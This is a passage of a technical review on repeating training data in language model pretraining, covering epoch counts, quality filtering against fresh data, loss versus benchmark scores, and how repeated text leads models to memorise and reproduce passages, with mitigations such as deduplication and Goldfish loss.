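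Training on a mixture explains more of the difference between code and Wikipedia. An extra pass over either displaces web pages, which teach a model little about code but are probably closer to encyclopaedic prose. In Sedova and colleagues' mixture law, the best number of passes rises with the value of a target token relative to a generic one, so code could have a higher best count than Wikipedia without tolerating repetition any better. Li and colleagues' second experiment supports this, because code behaved much like Wikipedia when they kept the amount of web text fixed. Mathematics kept its advantage, which makes it the strongest case for a domain that really tolerates more repetition.

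The two studies also use different units. Li and colleagues report loss per token, and Chai and Xiong report bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A loss of 2.0 nats per token is 0.64 bits per byte if tokens average 4.5 bytes, but 0.96 if they average 3. Measuring loss in bits per byte could therefore reorder the domains by loss and alter the −0.944 correlation. Each domain's best number of passes would stay the same, because the conversion divides all of that domain's losses by the same constant.

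Chai and Xiong gave every source the same number of tokens, but repetitive text such as code contains less distinct information per token. Their 200 million tokens of code may therefore have acted like a smaller corpus than 200 million tokens of books, and models overfit smaller corpora sooner. Nobody has yet tested this by matching sources on information content instead of tokens.

### Ten more corpora

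Shin and Kim's experiments provide a further check, although they mainly studied a method for reducing overfitting. They trained a 336-million-parameter model on each corpus for 10,000 steps, or about 22 epochs on the larger corpora. The table shows their runs without the method.

| Corpus | Lowest loss per token | Epochs at lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Korean web pages | 4.91 | 4.4 |
| Japanese web pages | 4.70 | 4.4 |
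| Korean speech transcripts | 3.37 | 4.0 |
| Database definitions (SQL) | 2.40 | 7.1 |
| Code | 1.86 | 4.4 |
| Database definitions with queries (SQL) | 1.44 | 6.6 |
| System logs | 0.93 | 6.3 |
| Chess moves | 0.84 | 3.8 |
| Census records | 0.26 | 2.1 |
| Road accident records | 0.17 | 6.0 |

Across all ten corpora, the correlation between the lowest loss and the number of epochs needed to reach it is about −0.06, so loss barely predicts how long repetition helps. The census and accident records both have very low losses, but the best number of epochs was 2.1 for one and 6.0 for the other. Differences in corpus size partly confound this comparison. Among the six corpora with 7.4 million tokens each, the correlation is about −0.8, closer to what Li and colleagues found, but the system logs and accident records account for almost all of it. Code and web pages reached their lowest loss after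 the same number of epochs.

The later rise in loss contradicts Chai and Xiong. Shin and Kim expected loss to rise more on less predictable text, and their figures imply that it rose by about 2.5 per token on Korean web pages, 1.1 on code and 0.1 on accident records. As a fraction of the lowest loss, the three rises are similar, at roughly half to two thirds.

The model in these runs had about 0.02 unique tokens per parameter, compared with more than three in Chai and Xiong's seven-source experiment, so it could memorise its training text far more easily. The effect of entropy may therefore depend on how scarce the text is. Until someone varies entropy and scarcity together, neither loss nor entropy can replace a direct test of how a particular source responds to repetition.

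## Do benchmark scores favour repeating the best data or adding weaker fresh data?

Models trained for four to ten epochs on a well-filtered web dataset have usually scored higher on benchmarks than models trained for one epoch on a weaker dataset. This advantage can disappear when the filtered dataset is so small that training repeats it dozens of times, or when the developer has far more compute than text. Repeating better documents more often than weaker ones may work better than either approach.

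Developers face this choice when they filter data, because for a fixed training budget a stricter filter raises both the average quality of the data and the number of passes over it. Suppose a developer has 1 trillion tokens of web text and a training budget of 1 trillion tokens. Keeping all the text means one pass, while keeping the best tenth means ten passes over 100 billion tokens. Because repeats lose value, the model eventually learns more from a new page of lower quality than from repeating a good one.

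### Ten passes against one

Fang and colleagues tested this choice with RefinedWeb and DCLM-baseline, which is the best-scoring tenth of RefinedWeb, so ten passes over DCLM-baseline use as many tokens as one pass over RefinedWeb. Their largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The table shows the average score on 22 tasks for models trained on DCLM-baseline, with random guessing scored as zero.

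| Passes | Unique tokens | Default weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 252 billion | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 126 billion | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 50 billion | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 25 billion | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Ten passes over DCLM-baseline text beat a single pass over RefinedWeb only with stronger weight decay. With the default setting, ten passes scored 6.1 points below one pass over fresh DCLM-baseline text. Doubling the weight decay reduced that gap to 2.7 points, a gain of 3.4. Because ten passes did not beat RefinedWeb before this gain, they can't have won by more than 3.4 points after it. The result held across compute budgets that differed by orders of magnitude, and the lead was larger on MMLU.

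Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. This would roughly triple it for ten passes, although doubling it worked better in their test.

In another set of runs, they fixed the model size and token budget, then reduced the number of unique DCLM-baseline tokens until the score fell to that of a single pass over RefinedWeb. Models with more training tokens per parameter could repeat DCLM-baseline more times before reaching this break-even point. Enlarging the model without adding tokens lowered the break-even number of passes, and increasing both together did not consistently raise it. Chai and Xiong's half-value count follows the same pattern. But extra tokens per parameter bring diminishing returns, so a developer would not choose a very long run just to make repetition safer.

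### A test in German

Languages other than English have less web text, so strict filtering leads to repetition sooner. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) filtered 496 million German web documents for coherence, information content and educational value. Only 5% passed all three filters, leaving 28 billion tokens. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens and averaged the models' scores on six benchmarks.

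| Training text | Unique tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent documents | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
| Educational documents | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| Documents that passed all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| An outside team's filtered set | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strictest set beat the random sample by 4.9 points, and by 5.1 points with 1-billion-parameter models. It stayed ahead when Aynetdinov and colleagues doubled the budget to 200 billion tokens, which required 7.2 passes over the filtered set but no repetition of the random sample. The lead also remained after instruction tuning, a later stage in which models learn to follow requests. After 200 billion tokens, the smaller model answered 19.7% of test prompts correctly when trained on the filtered set and 11.2% when trained on the random sample.

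However, the random sample is a weak baseline. Removing only the incoherent documents gained 2.1 points without any repetition, so the advantage over reasonably clean fresh text was 2.8 points. The filters also suit the benchmarks, several of which test school science. The strictest set gained 9.5 points over the random sample on the easier science test but only 4.0 on LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. On LAMBADA, one pass over the coherent documents did slightly better than the strictest set. Each dataset also had its own tokeniser, and 100 billion tokens of the filtered text contained about 13% more words than 100 billion tokens of the random sample.

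The outside team's filtered dataset did worse than random text, so repeating filtered data helps only if the filter is good. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute the poor result to the weaker models used to score the dataset's documents.

### When weaker data wins

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) made an early argument that filtering must depend on compute, based on experiments with CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions. The researchers started with 128 million picture-caption pairs and used a common filter to keep the best 10%. When training lasted for 128 million samples, or ten passes over the filtered set, filtering raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. The advantage shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million samples, or 35 passes over the filtered set, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

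Goyal and colleagues also varied how much of the pool two other filters kept. Strict thresholds did best in short runs and loose ones in long runs. The researchers explain this with a model in which a sample's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repeats. The exact crossover may not apply to language models, because CLIP learns by comparing pairs with one another, and the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the dataset's size. But the ten-pass result agrees with that of Fang and colleagues, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

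Sedova and colleagues found a similar crossover in language models, measured by held-out loss. They ranked web documents with a quality classifier, then trained models with about 100 million parameters on mixtures of a limited high-quality set and fresh general web text. The strictest set, the top 1%, contained only 26 million tokens. Looser sets contained documents from the 95th to 99th percentiles or from the 90th to 99th. For each set, they varied its share of the mixture from 10% to 100% and kept the best result.

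The 95th-to-99th set gave the lowest loss for the first 5 billion training tokens, after which the broader 90th-to-99th set overtook it. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the broader set and 2.80 with the top 1%.

The large gap partly reflects the range of shares tested. Even at the lowest share, 10%, a 30-billion-token run passes over the top 1% about 115 times. The same researchers found the best results for German at 15 to 20 passes, which would have required a share below 2%. The 2.80 therefore shows the effect of extreme repetition, and the top 1% might have been competitive at a smaller share.

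With more text, repetition became less of a problem and quality mattered more. When Sedova and colleagues made every set five times larger, the broader set took the lead only after about 14 billion tokens. With sets ten times larger, the 95th-to-99th set stayed ahead for all 30 billion. In another test, they cut each quality level to about 135 million tokens so that all were repeated equally often, and the stricter filter led at every stage.

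An experiment by Marin, an open project for developing language models, also favoured less repetition. *High Quality Many Epochs vs. Lower quality fewer epoch* describes three runs with 1.4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 42 billion tokens. One model made 33 passes over a small, selected set of posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Another made 2.1 passes over a larger StackExchange set, and the third made less than one pass over web pages that a classifier had found similar to StackExchange. Marin reports that the model trained on web pages had by far the lowest loss on C4 and that the 33-pass model's loss rose during training. The model trained on web pages also predicted MMLU answers better.

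These runs are weak evidence about the effects of ordinary repetition. Two passes normally do almost no harm, yet the model trained on the larger StackExchange set still did worse than the one trained on web pages. The kind of text must explain much of that difference, since C4 consists of web pages. The comparison still suggests that 33 passes over 1.26 billion tokens are too many for a model of this size.

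The limit may be well below 33 passes. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two 850-million-parameter models on different blends of the same ranked web corpus. One model saw the top 5% about 16 times. The other saw it about ten times and trained on more lower-ranked text instead. Their losses on a set of benchmarks were similar early in training, but the 16-pass model improved more slowly after that and finished with a higher loss.

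### More compute favours looser filters

Fang and colleagues made only one pass over RefinedWeb, the weaker dataset. They expect that, for a developer with enough compute to repeat it too, a few passes over RefinedWeb would beat many passes over DCLM-baseline.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on unfiltered and filtered web text. The researchers took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters of varying strictness, and trained models on each version until further training stopped helping, with tuned weight decay. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. Models with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters.

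The amount of training needed for unfiltered text to beat filtered text grows quickly with the amount of text. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text beat the best result from RefinedWeb's filters after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that filtering would stop helping at about 10^30 arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far. Their results are therefore not a reason to avoid filtering now.

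Their small experiments also left extremely little filtered text. RefinedWeb's filters kept 13% of the text, about 87 million tokens, and the full DCLM-baseline filter kept about 14 million. In a separate check, they enlarged the DCLM-baseline set to 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered text still did better. They mainly measured loss on three text collections, but scores on three easy benchmarks followed roughly the same trend with more noise.

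At more ordinary budgets, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter loosens with compute. It selected documents that resembled benchmark tasks and measured average accuracy. When it filtered RefinedWeb, the best percentage of documents to keep was approximately

F = 0.006 × C^0.14

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Ten times as much compute therefore raises the percentage by a factor of about 1.4. For the 12.6-billion-parameter runs of Fang and colleagues, the formula gives about 8%, close to the 10% that DCLM-baseline keeps. The best threshold also depends on the starting data. At 10^23 operations, the study predicts that developers should keep 10% of RefinedWeb but 30% of Nemotron-CC, another web dataset.

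### How many more passes should better text get?

A developer can also use several quality levels at once and repeat the better ones more often. Liu and colleagues provide a formula for this. They divide a corpus into quality levels and estimate the information that a model gains from each as

f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR/log K))

Here f is the information density of the level, M is the number of unique tokens used from it, R is the number of passes and K is the total number of training tokens. The constant λ depends on model size and sets how quickly repeats lose value.

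Once the blend uses all the text at a given level, one more token from it adds f × λ × e^(−λR/log K). In the best blend, this gain is the same for any two levels that the model repeats, because otherwise moving a token from one to the other would help. It follows that

R₁ − R₂ = (log K/λ) × ln(f₁/f₂)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that log K/λ is 10. The better quality level should then get about seven more passes if it is twice as dense in information, but only about two more if it is 20% denser. Small differences in quality therefore justify only a few extra passes.

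Liu and colleagues searched for the best data blend for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. The blend they found took half its tokens from the top 5% of documents, at about 10 passes, and nearly all the rest from the next 15%, at about 3.3 passes. It gave a lower loss than the four other blends they tried.

*Olmo 3* tested a similar graded scheme against filters that keep every document above a quality threshold and repeat them all equally. The thresholds ranged from the top half of documents, repeated 1.1 times, to the top 5%, repeated 11.1 times. Averaged over the three reported measures, where lower is better, the filters scored between 0.93 and 0.95, and the graded scheme scored 0.82. Switching to the graded scheme therefore improved the score much more than changing the threshold did. In a related comparison, a version that adjusted for quality but not for topic scored 0.88, so a better balance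 of topics may explain part of the advantage.

### Copy counts for individual documents

Fang and colleagues applied the graded approach to individual documents. DCLM-baseline already contains many near-copies because its developers removed duplicates within separate parts of the dataset rather than across the whole. In a version built from a large crawl, a thorough search would remove 83% of the documents as duplicates.

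The number of copies was a useful sign of quality. Keeping one copy of each document that occurred at least seven times discarded over 96% of the documents, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a sample of what remained averaged 45.8 on the 22 tasks, compared with 44.4 for a random sample of the original dataset. Removing all duplicates before sampling gave 41.7, probably because frequently copied documents were then no more likely to be sampled than others.

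The researchers then set the number of copies directly. They ranked each document by its classifier score, in some tests combined with its original number of copies, and used a simple function to convert the rank into a target number of copies. If a document already occurs c times, then for each occurrence the program keeps each desired copy with probability 1/c, so the number of copies matches the target on average. They trained each 7-billion-parameter model on 138 billion tokens.

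| Available text | Selection | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 trillion tokens | random sample | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| 3.8 trillion tokens | best documents, one copy each | 46.1 | 46.0 |
| 3.8 trillion tokens | best documents, four copies each | 44.6 | 38.5 |
| 3.8 trillion tokens | up to four copies, more for better documents | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| 280 billion tokens | sample with its natural duplicates | 34.1 | 25.1 |
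| 280 billion tokens | as many different documents as possible, about three copies each | 40.4 | 28.3 |
| 280 billion tokens | best documents, five copies each | 40.4 | 29.4 |
| 280 billion tokens | up to five copies, more for better documents | 41.2 | 30.4 |

With 3.8 trillion tokens available, the developer could fill the run with good documents without repeating any, and extra copies only reduced variety. When only 280 billion were available, many of them duplicates, some repetition was unavoidable and the graded scheme scored highest. It led the other two deliberate schemes by only 0.8 points, while all three gained 6 to 7 points over leaving the duplicates as they were. Controlling the number of copies clearly helped, but these runs don't establish which scheme is best.

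### Does held-out loss predict benchmark scores?

Several of the results that favour weaker fresh data are based on held-out loss, while those that favour repetition are based on benchmark scores. If repetition affects the two measures differently, which option looks better could depend on the measure used.

Qin and colleagues found a close link between held-out loss and benchmark results. They compared models of different sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited dataset, on two groups of tasks. For one group, which included mathematics and coding, they measured how well each model predicted the correct answer, because small models rarely produce it themselves. For the other, they measured ordinary accuracy. In both groups, results from all the models fell on a single curve when plotted against held-out loss.

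Late in a heavily repeated run, benchmark accuracy can keep rising after held-out loss has started to rise. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this on multiple-choice benchmarks for a standard 1-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion unique tokens. Accuracy on these benchmarks depends only on whether the model gives the correct option a higher probability than the others. In an invented example, if the loss on the correct option rises from 2.0 to 2.4 while the loss on a wrong one rises from 2.1 to 3.0, both become less probable, but the gap between their losses grows from 0.1 to 0.6. The study found that this gap did widen. On coding tasks, where the model must write the answer itself, scores eventually fell, usually after the loss had begun to rise.

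This helps explain why Fang and colleagues saw clear diminishing returns in perplexity on C4 but not in their 22-task average. The 64-epoch result does not show that heavy repetition is harmless, because it compares a model with its own earlier state, not with a model trained on fresh text. In Muennighoff and colleagues' equal-compute comparison, benchmark scores after 44 epochs were far below those for fresh text.

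Loss is also less reliable for comparing datasets of different quality, because the result depends on which held-out text is used. Mohri and colleagues cite earlier work in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores without lowering loss on high-quality text. Qin and colleagues' single curve therefore supports using loss to choose how many passes to make over a given corpus, but choosing between a strict and a loose filter also requires benchmarks.

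### How much of the difference is noise?

Benchmark scores from a single run vary by chance. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared eight 150-million-parameter models trained on limited data. All seven that varied the repeated text had better average accuracy than the one that did not, but the models ranked differently by loss than by accuracy. A difference of 0.05 in loss, which is large for such a comparison, corresponded to only 1 to 2 percentage points of average accuracy.

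*Recycling the Web* (2025), a study of rewriting web pages for training, includes a check on this noise. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 144 billion tokens, using two filter thresholds and two starting pool sizes.

| Text kept | Starting pool | Passes | 22-task average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 140 billion tokens | 10 | 34.5 | 25.8 |
| Top 20% | 140 billion tokens | 5 | 35.1 | 24.4 |
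| Top 10% | 280 billion tokens | 5 | 35.6 | 26.8 |
| Top 20% | 280 billion tokens | 2.6 | 34.4 | 24.4 |

With the smaller pool, the looser filter gave a higher 22-task average and the stricter one a higher MMLU score, though every model's MMLU score was close to the 25% expected from guessing. Doubling the pool for the top 20% provided twice as much text of the same quality and halved the repetition, but the average fell by 0.7 points. More fresh text of equal quality should not make a model worse, so the drop is probably noise. The looser filter's 0.6-point advantage, with five passes instead of ten, is no larger, so it does not show which filter is better.

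The lead that Fang and colleagues found for ten passes is more credible because it recurred at several compute budgets. The German result recurred at two model sizes, with a lead of about 5 points over random text. For smaller differences, developers need to repeat the runs with different random seeds before choosing a filter.

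## When does a model memorise repeated text, and is that the same as overfitting?

Memorisation differs from overfitting because a model can learn to reproduce a passage word for word while its held-out loss is still falling. In experiments that planted book passages in web text, models with 8 billion parameters began to reproduce them at length after about 16 exposures, and models with 1 billion parameters needed about 64. An epoch cap that protects held-out loss may therefore still let a model reveal private or copyrighted text.

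### Three measures

The most direct test of memorisation is verbatim extraction. Researchers give the model the opening of a training passage and let it continue, usually with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Some studies count only exact matches with the original. Others use Rouge-L, the length of the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, divided by the length of the original. Unrelated passages from books score about 0.18.

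A second measure is the probability that the model assigns to the whole passage, given the prompt. For a passage of m tokens this is

p = e^(−m × loss) = perplexity^(−m)

where the loss is the average over those m tokens. Someone who samples n random continuations will get the exact passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Greedy decoding can reproduce a passage that random sampling would almost never produce, and it can miss one that sampling would often produce. If the correct token has a probability of 0.6 at each of 50 steps, greedy decoding reproduces the passage exactly, but a random sample would match it less than once in 100 billion attempts. If 49 of the correct tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.45 while a wrong token has 0.55, greedy decoding fails, but about one random sample in four matches the passage.

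The third measure is the gap between the loss on unseen text and the loss on similar text from the training data. Overfitting requires the loss on unseen text to rise, so a wide gap alone does not show it. The table uses invented numbers to follow a 50-token passage through a training run.

| Stage of training | Held-out loss | Loss on the passage | Gap | Probability of the passage | Greedy copy |
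|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 10^−65 | no |
| Middle | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10^−33 | no |
| Late | 2.6 | 0.02 | 2.58 | 0.37 | yes |

All three measures of memorisation rise while held-out loss improves. This is possible because a single passage makes up so little of the training data that memorising it barely affects how the model predicts other text.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) compared matched pairs of models. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text with book passages, biographies, chats and test questions inserted up to 256 times each. The insertions made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token run. The models trained with insertions memorised many of them, but the researchers found no loss of general ability. For example, when models with 1 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, both versions answered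 72% of the questions correctly on an easy science test.

### Early findings

Carlini and colleagues found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023) that extraction of training text becomes more likely with more repeats, larger models and longer prompts. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) recount this result in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, where each doubling of the number of repeats adds about the same amount of extraction. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reported that larger models can memorise more of their training data before they start to overfit.

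In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee and colleagues found that deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies from a corpus, greatly reduced memorisation without harming performance on other tasks. Kandpal and colleagues showed in the same year that deduplication also makes extraction attacks less successful.

Deduplication prevents extreme repetition of individual documents, even if the developer then repeats the cleaned corpus. The number of times a model trains on a document is the number of copies in the source times the number of passes. If a page has 30 copies and the model makes four passes over the source, it trains on that page 120 times, compared with four times after deduplication.

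### Planted passages

In studies of existing models, it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of content, since a text that is copied often may also be easy to predict. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the repeat counts at random. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 98% of them from educational web pages and 2% from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They planted 500 segments of 8,192 tokens for each repeat count, which ranged from 1 to 128.

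The table shows the longest continuation each model reproduced exactly from a 50-token prompt. The number in brackets is how many of the 500 segments reached that length.

| Exposures | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
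| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

With fewer than eight exposures, no model reproduced 50 tokens. After 128 exposures, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens of nearly half the segments. It also predicted other text best, with a perplexity of 13.2 on a Wikipedia test, compared with 18.7 for the smallest model. So across these models, extraction rose as held-out loss fell.

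Substantial recall, measured by Rouge-L, began at about 64 exposures for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest. Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only two or three exposures. A simple power law fitted to their three thresholds gives about four, but both estimates rely on those rounded thresholds and extrapolate to a model nine times the size of the largest one tested.

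The probability a model assigns to a passage rises well before the model can recite it. The next table shows this for the 8-billion-parameter model, with 500-token prompts and continuations. The last column converts each perplexity into the probability of a 50-token passage.

| Exposures | Perplexity on the passage | Rouge-L | Implied probability of 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 | 0.185 | 10^−60 |
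| 8 | 3.4 | 0.191 | 10^−27 |
| 64 | 1.023 | 0.888 | 0.32 |
| 128 | 1.012 | 0.965 | 0.55 |

As the number of exposures rose from one to eight, the model became far better at predicting the passage, but its Rouge-L score stayed near the level for unrelated text. A developer who tested only for extraction would have missed this improvement.

Extraction also depends on a passage's position in the training segment. Earlier work had found that longer prompts bring out more memorised text, but the two smaller models recalled most with prompts of about 50 tokens taken from the start of a segment. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began further in. Xu and colleagues then put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, different each time, in front of the repeated passage. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L score was only 0.18, but its perplexity on the passage had fallen to 3.6,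 from 82 after one exposure. The model had therefore learned a lot about the text that this test could not extract.

In one of their experiments, memorisation and held-out loss did increase together. Quadrupling the batch size while keeping the total number of tokens fixed raised the 1-billion-parameter model's Rouge-L score on the most repeated passages by up to 0.15, and its perplexity on the Wikipedia test from 18.7 to 22.9. The larger batches meant a quarter as many parameter updates, which may explain both changes.

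### Does a larger corpus dilute memorisation?

The *Hubble* models can be used to test this because Wei and colleagues inserted the same text, the same number of times, into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly every test, memorisation increased more slowly with the number of copies in the 500-billion-token run. At the same number of copies, models with 8 billion parameters memorised more than models with 1 billion, as in the experiments with Gutenberg books.

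A larger corpus weakened memorisation but did not remove it. The table shows how well loss alone separates inserted text from similar text the model had never seen, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that a random inserted item has a lower loss than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies | Passages from little-read books | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
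|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A more refined attack raised the figures for four copies to 0.62, 0.69 and 0.73. Exact copying was harder to detect. For recent Wikipedia passages in the 100-billion-token run, four copies of a passage had a detectable effect on the 8-billion-parameter model's loss, but the rate of exact matches began to rise only at 16 copies.

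Dilution reduces memorisation only if the number of exposures stays the same. In *Hubble*, the corpus grew fivefold while the amount of inserted text stayed fixed. A developer who lengthens a run without changing the blend also repeats every source more times, so each document keeps the same share of the training data. If frequency relative to corpus size determines memorisation, as Wei and colleagues conclude, lengthening the run this way would give little protection against it.

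Memorisation also depends on when the model sees the text. When the researchers inserted the text only during the first quarter of a 100-billion-token run, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten it. Inserting it only during the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading the copies throughout the run. Chai and Xiong found that the arrangement of repeats also affects held-out loss, which rises when the same data is replayed consecutively.

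### Books in a 15-trillion-token run

The largest test with planted text comes from *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on two openly documented multilingual models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their developers planted Gutenberg passages up to 128 times in a training run of 15 trillion tokens. Neither model generally memorised the passages. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Rouge-L was 0.178 on passages absent from its training data and 0.188 on those repeated 128 times.

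These models were trained with Goldfish loss, a method designed to prevent recitation. It leaves a small fraction of tokens out of the loss (2% in *Apertus*). A fixed rule selects them based on the preceding 50 tokens, so the same tokens are left out every time a passage is repeated. The model never learns to predict those tokens in that context. When it starts to reproduce the passage, it may therefore get one of them wrong, and the text after an error usually differs from the original.

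In an extreme test, *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model for 100 further epochs on 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 articles verbatim with ordinary training, but none with Goldfish loss, which left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss. Xu and colleagues left out only 2%, as in *Apertus*, when training an 8-billion-parameter model. After 128 exposures, Rouge-L overlap with the original text stayed below 0.4, whereas ordinary training pushed it above 0.95 for most passages. Benchmark scores were about the same under both methods.

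Goldfish loss may not fully explain the *Apertus* result. The corpus was about 180 times larger than the one in the earlier Gutenberg experiments, and the last 3 trillion tokens contained none of the planted passages, so dilution and forgetting probably contributed. Nobody can separate these effects without a matching run under ordinary training. The evidence on forgetting is also mixed. Among the best-remembered passages, those planted in the first 9 trillion tokens were recalled better than those planted later. This is the reverse of the *Hubble* result, although the two sets of passages may have differed in difficulty.

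The method failed on famous works. Of 10,672 tests, 22 produced a Rouge-L score of at least 0.7, all on texts such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. Many web pages contain these texts with slightly different line breaks or spacing. A difference of one token changes which tokens the rule leaves out, so a model can learn from one version the tokens left out of another. The planted count also understated how many times the models had trained on these works.

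In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) recovered parts of copyrighted books, so extraction is not limited to planted or out-of-copyright text.

### Repeats that deduplication misses

Deduplication programs look for matching strings of text, so they keep translations, paraphrases and separate accounts of the same facts. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that such documents act more and more like repeats as models improve.

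One study translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German. For a range of models, it computed the gradient for every version, which is the direction in which training on that text would move the parameters. If two texts move the parameters in the same direction, the second partly repeats the first. In weaker models, the gradients for a page and its translation were often no more aligned than those for two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, they were consistently more aligned.

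Near-duplicates in meaning also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues converted about 190 million pages into numerical summaries of their content and measured how close each page was to its nearest neighbour. As the sample grew to about a million pages, this distance shrank along a regular curve, but it shrank much faster in samples of more than 10 million. In a corpus of web pages rewritten by a language model, the faster decline appeared at about a tenth of that sample size.

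A simple formula combines the two effects. Suppose a model trains on n documents that express K distinct meanings, and ρ measures how closely the gradients of two documents with the same meaning agree, from 0 to 1. The average gradient is then about as informative as one from

n_eff = n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1)/K)

independent documents. If 10 million documents express 5 million meanings, they are worth about 8.3 million independent documents when ρ is 0.1 and 5 million when ρ is 0.5. As n grows, the total can never exceed K/ρ, and this limit falls as stronger models raise ρ.

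An epoch count therefore understates a model's exposure to ideas, even if it is correct for documents. Suppose every page had one paraphrase in the corpus, and each paraphrase had half the effect of an exact repeat. Four passes would then amount to six exposures to each idea.

It is less clear whether this exposure does harm. Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute for paraphrases, because models large enough to recognise paraphrases were too expensive to train. They trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on data drawn from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. When the pool was small, the larger models fell further behind matching models trained on fresh data. But each model trained on tokens in proportion to its size, so the largest also made about ten times as many passes over the same pool as the smallest, which alone would widen the gap. The experiment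 shows that extrapolating from small models can be badly wrong when the pool is small, but it does not show that paraphrases raise the loss of large models.

### Repetition and factual knowledge

Some memorisation is useful, because a model can answer many factual questions only if it has retained the relevant facts from its training text. In *Hubble*, inserting a trivia question and its answer into the training text just once raised accuracy on such questions. When the training text included 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the rest. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt gave only the person's name.

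Varied wording can make the knowledge easier to use. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrases of each biography. At high repeat counts, it answered name-only questions more accurately than the model trained on exact copies. However, the model still failed MMLU questions after training on paraphrases of them. Exact repetition can also teach a format instead of a fact. On WinoGrande, a test of which noun a sentence refers to, models did worse on memorised questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

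Moving private text to the start of a training run helps the model forget it, but the same forgetting would affect useful facts that appear only early on. Facts that the model should keep also need to appear later in training.

A source's share of the blend may matter as well as its number of passes. If a source is below the critical share that Li and colleagues mention, a longer run with the same blend may not help the model learn it, because the run adds passes but leaves the share unchanged. But the threshold cannot be the same percentage for all models and texts. The inserted text in *Hubble* made up less than a thousandth of the training data, and the 8-billion-parameter model still learned the biographies it saw 16 times.

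### Would an epoch cap prevent extraction?

A cap of four epochs offers some protection against memorisation. In the Gutenberg experiments, no model with up to 8 billion parameters reproduced 50 tokens after four exposures, though text repeated four times already left detectable traces in the *Hubble* models. Higher caps are riskier. Sedova and colleagues found the lowest loss on a scarce source at 15 to 20 passes, about the number at which 8-billion-parameter models began to reproduce books planted in their training data. But the models Sedova and colleagues trained had at most 805 million parameters, and models of that size seem to need several times as many exposures to begin doing so.

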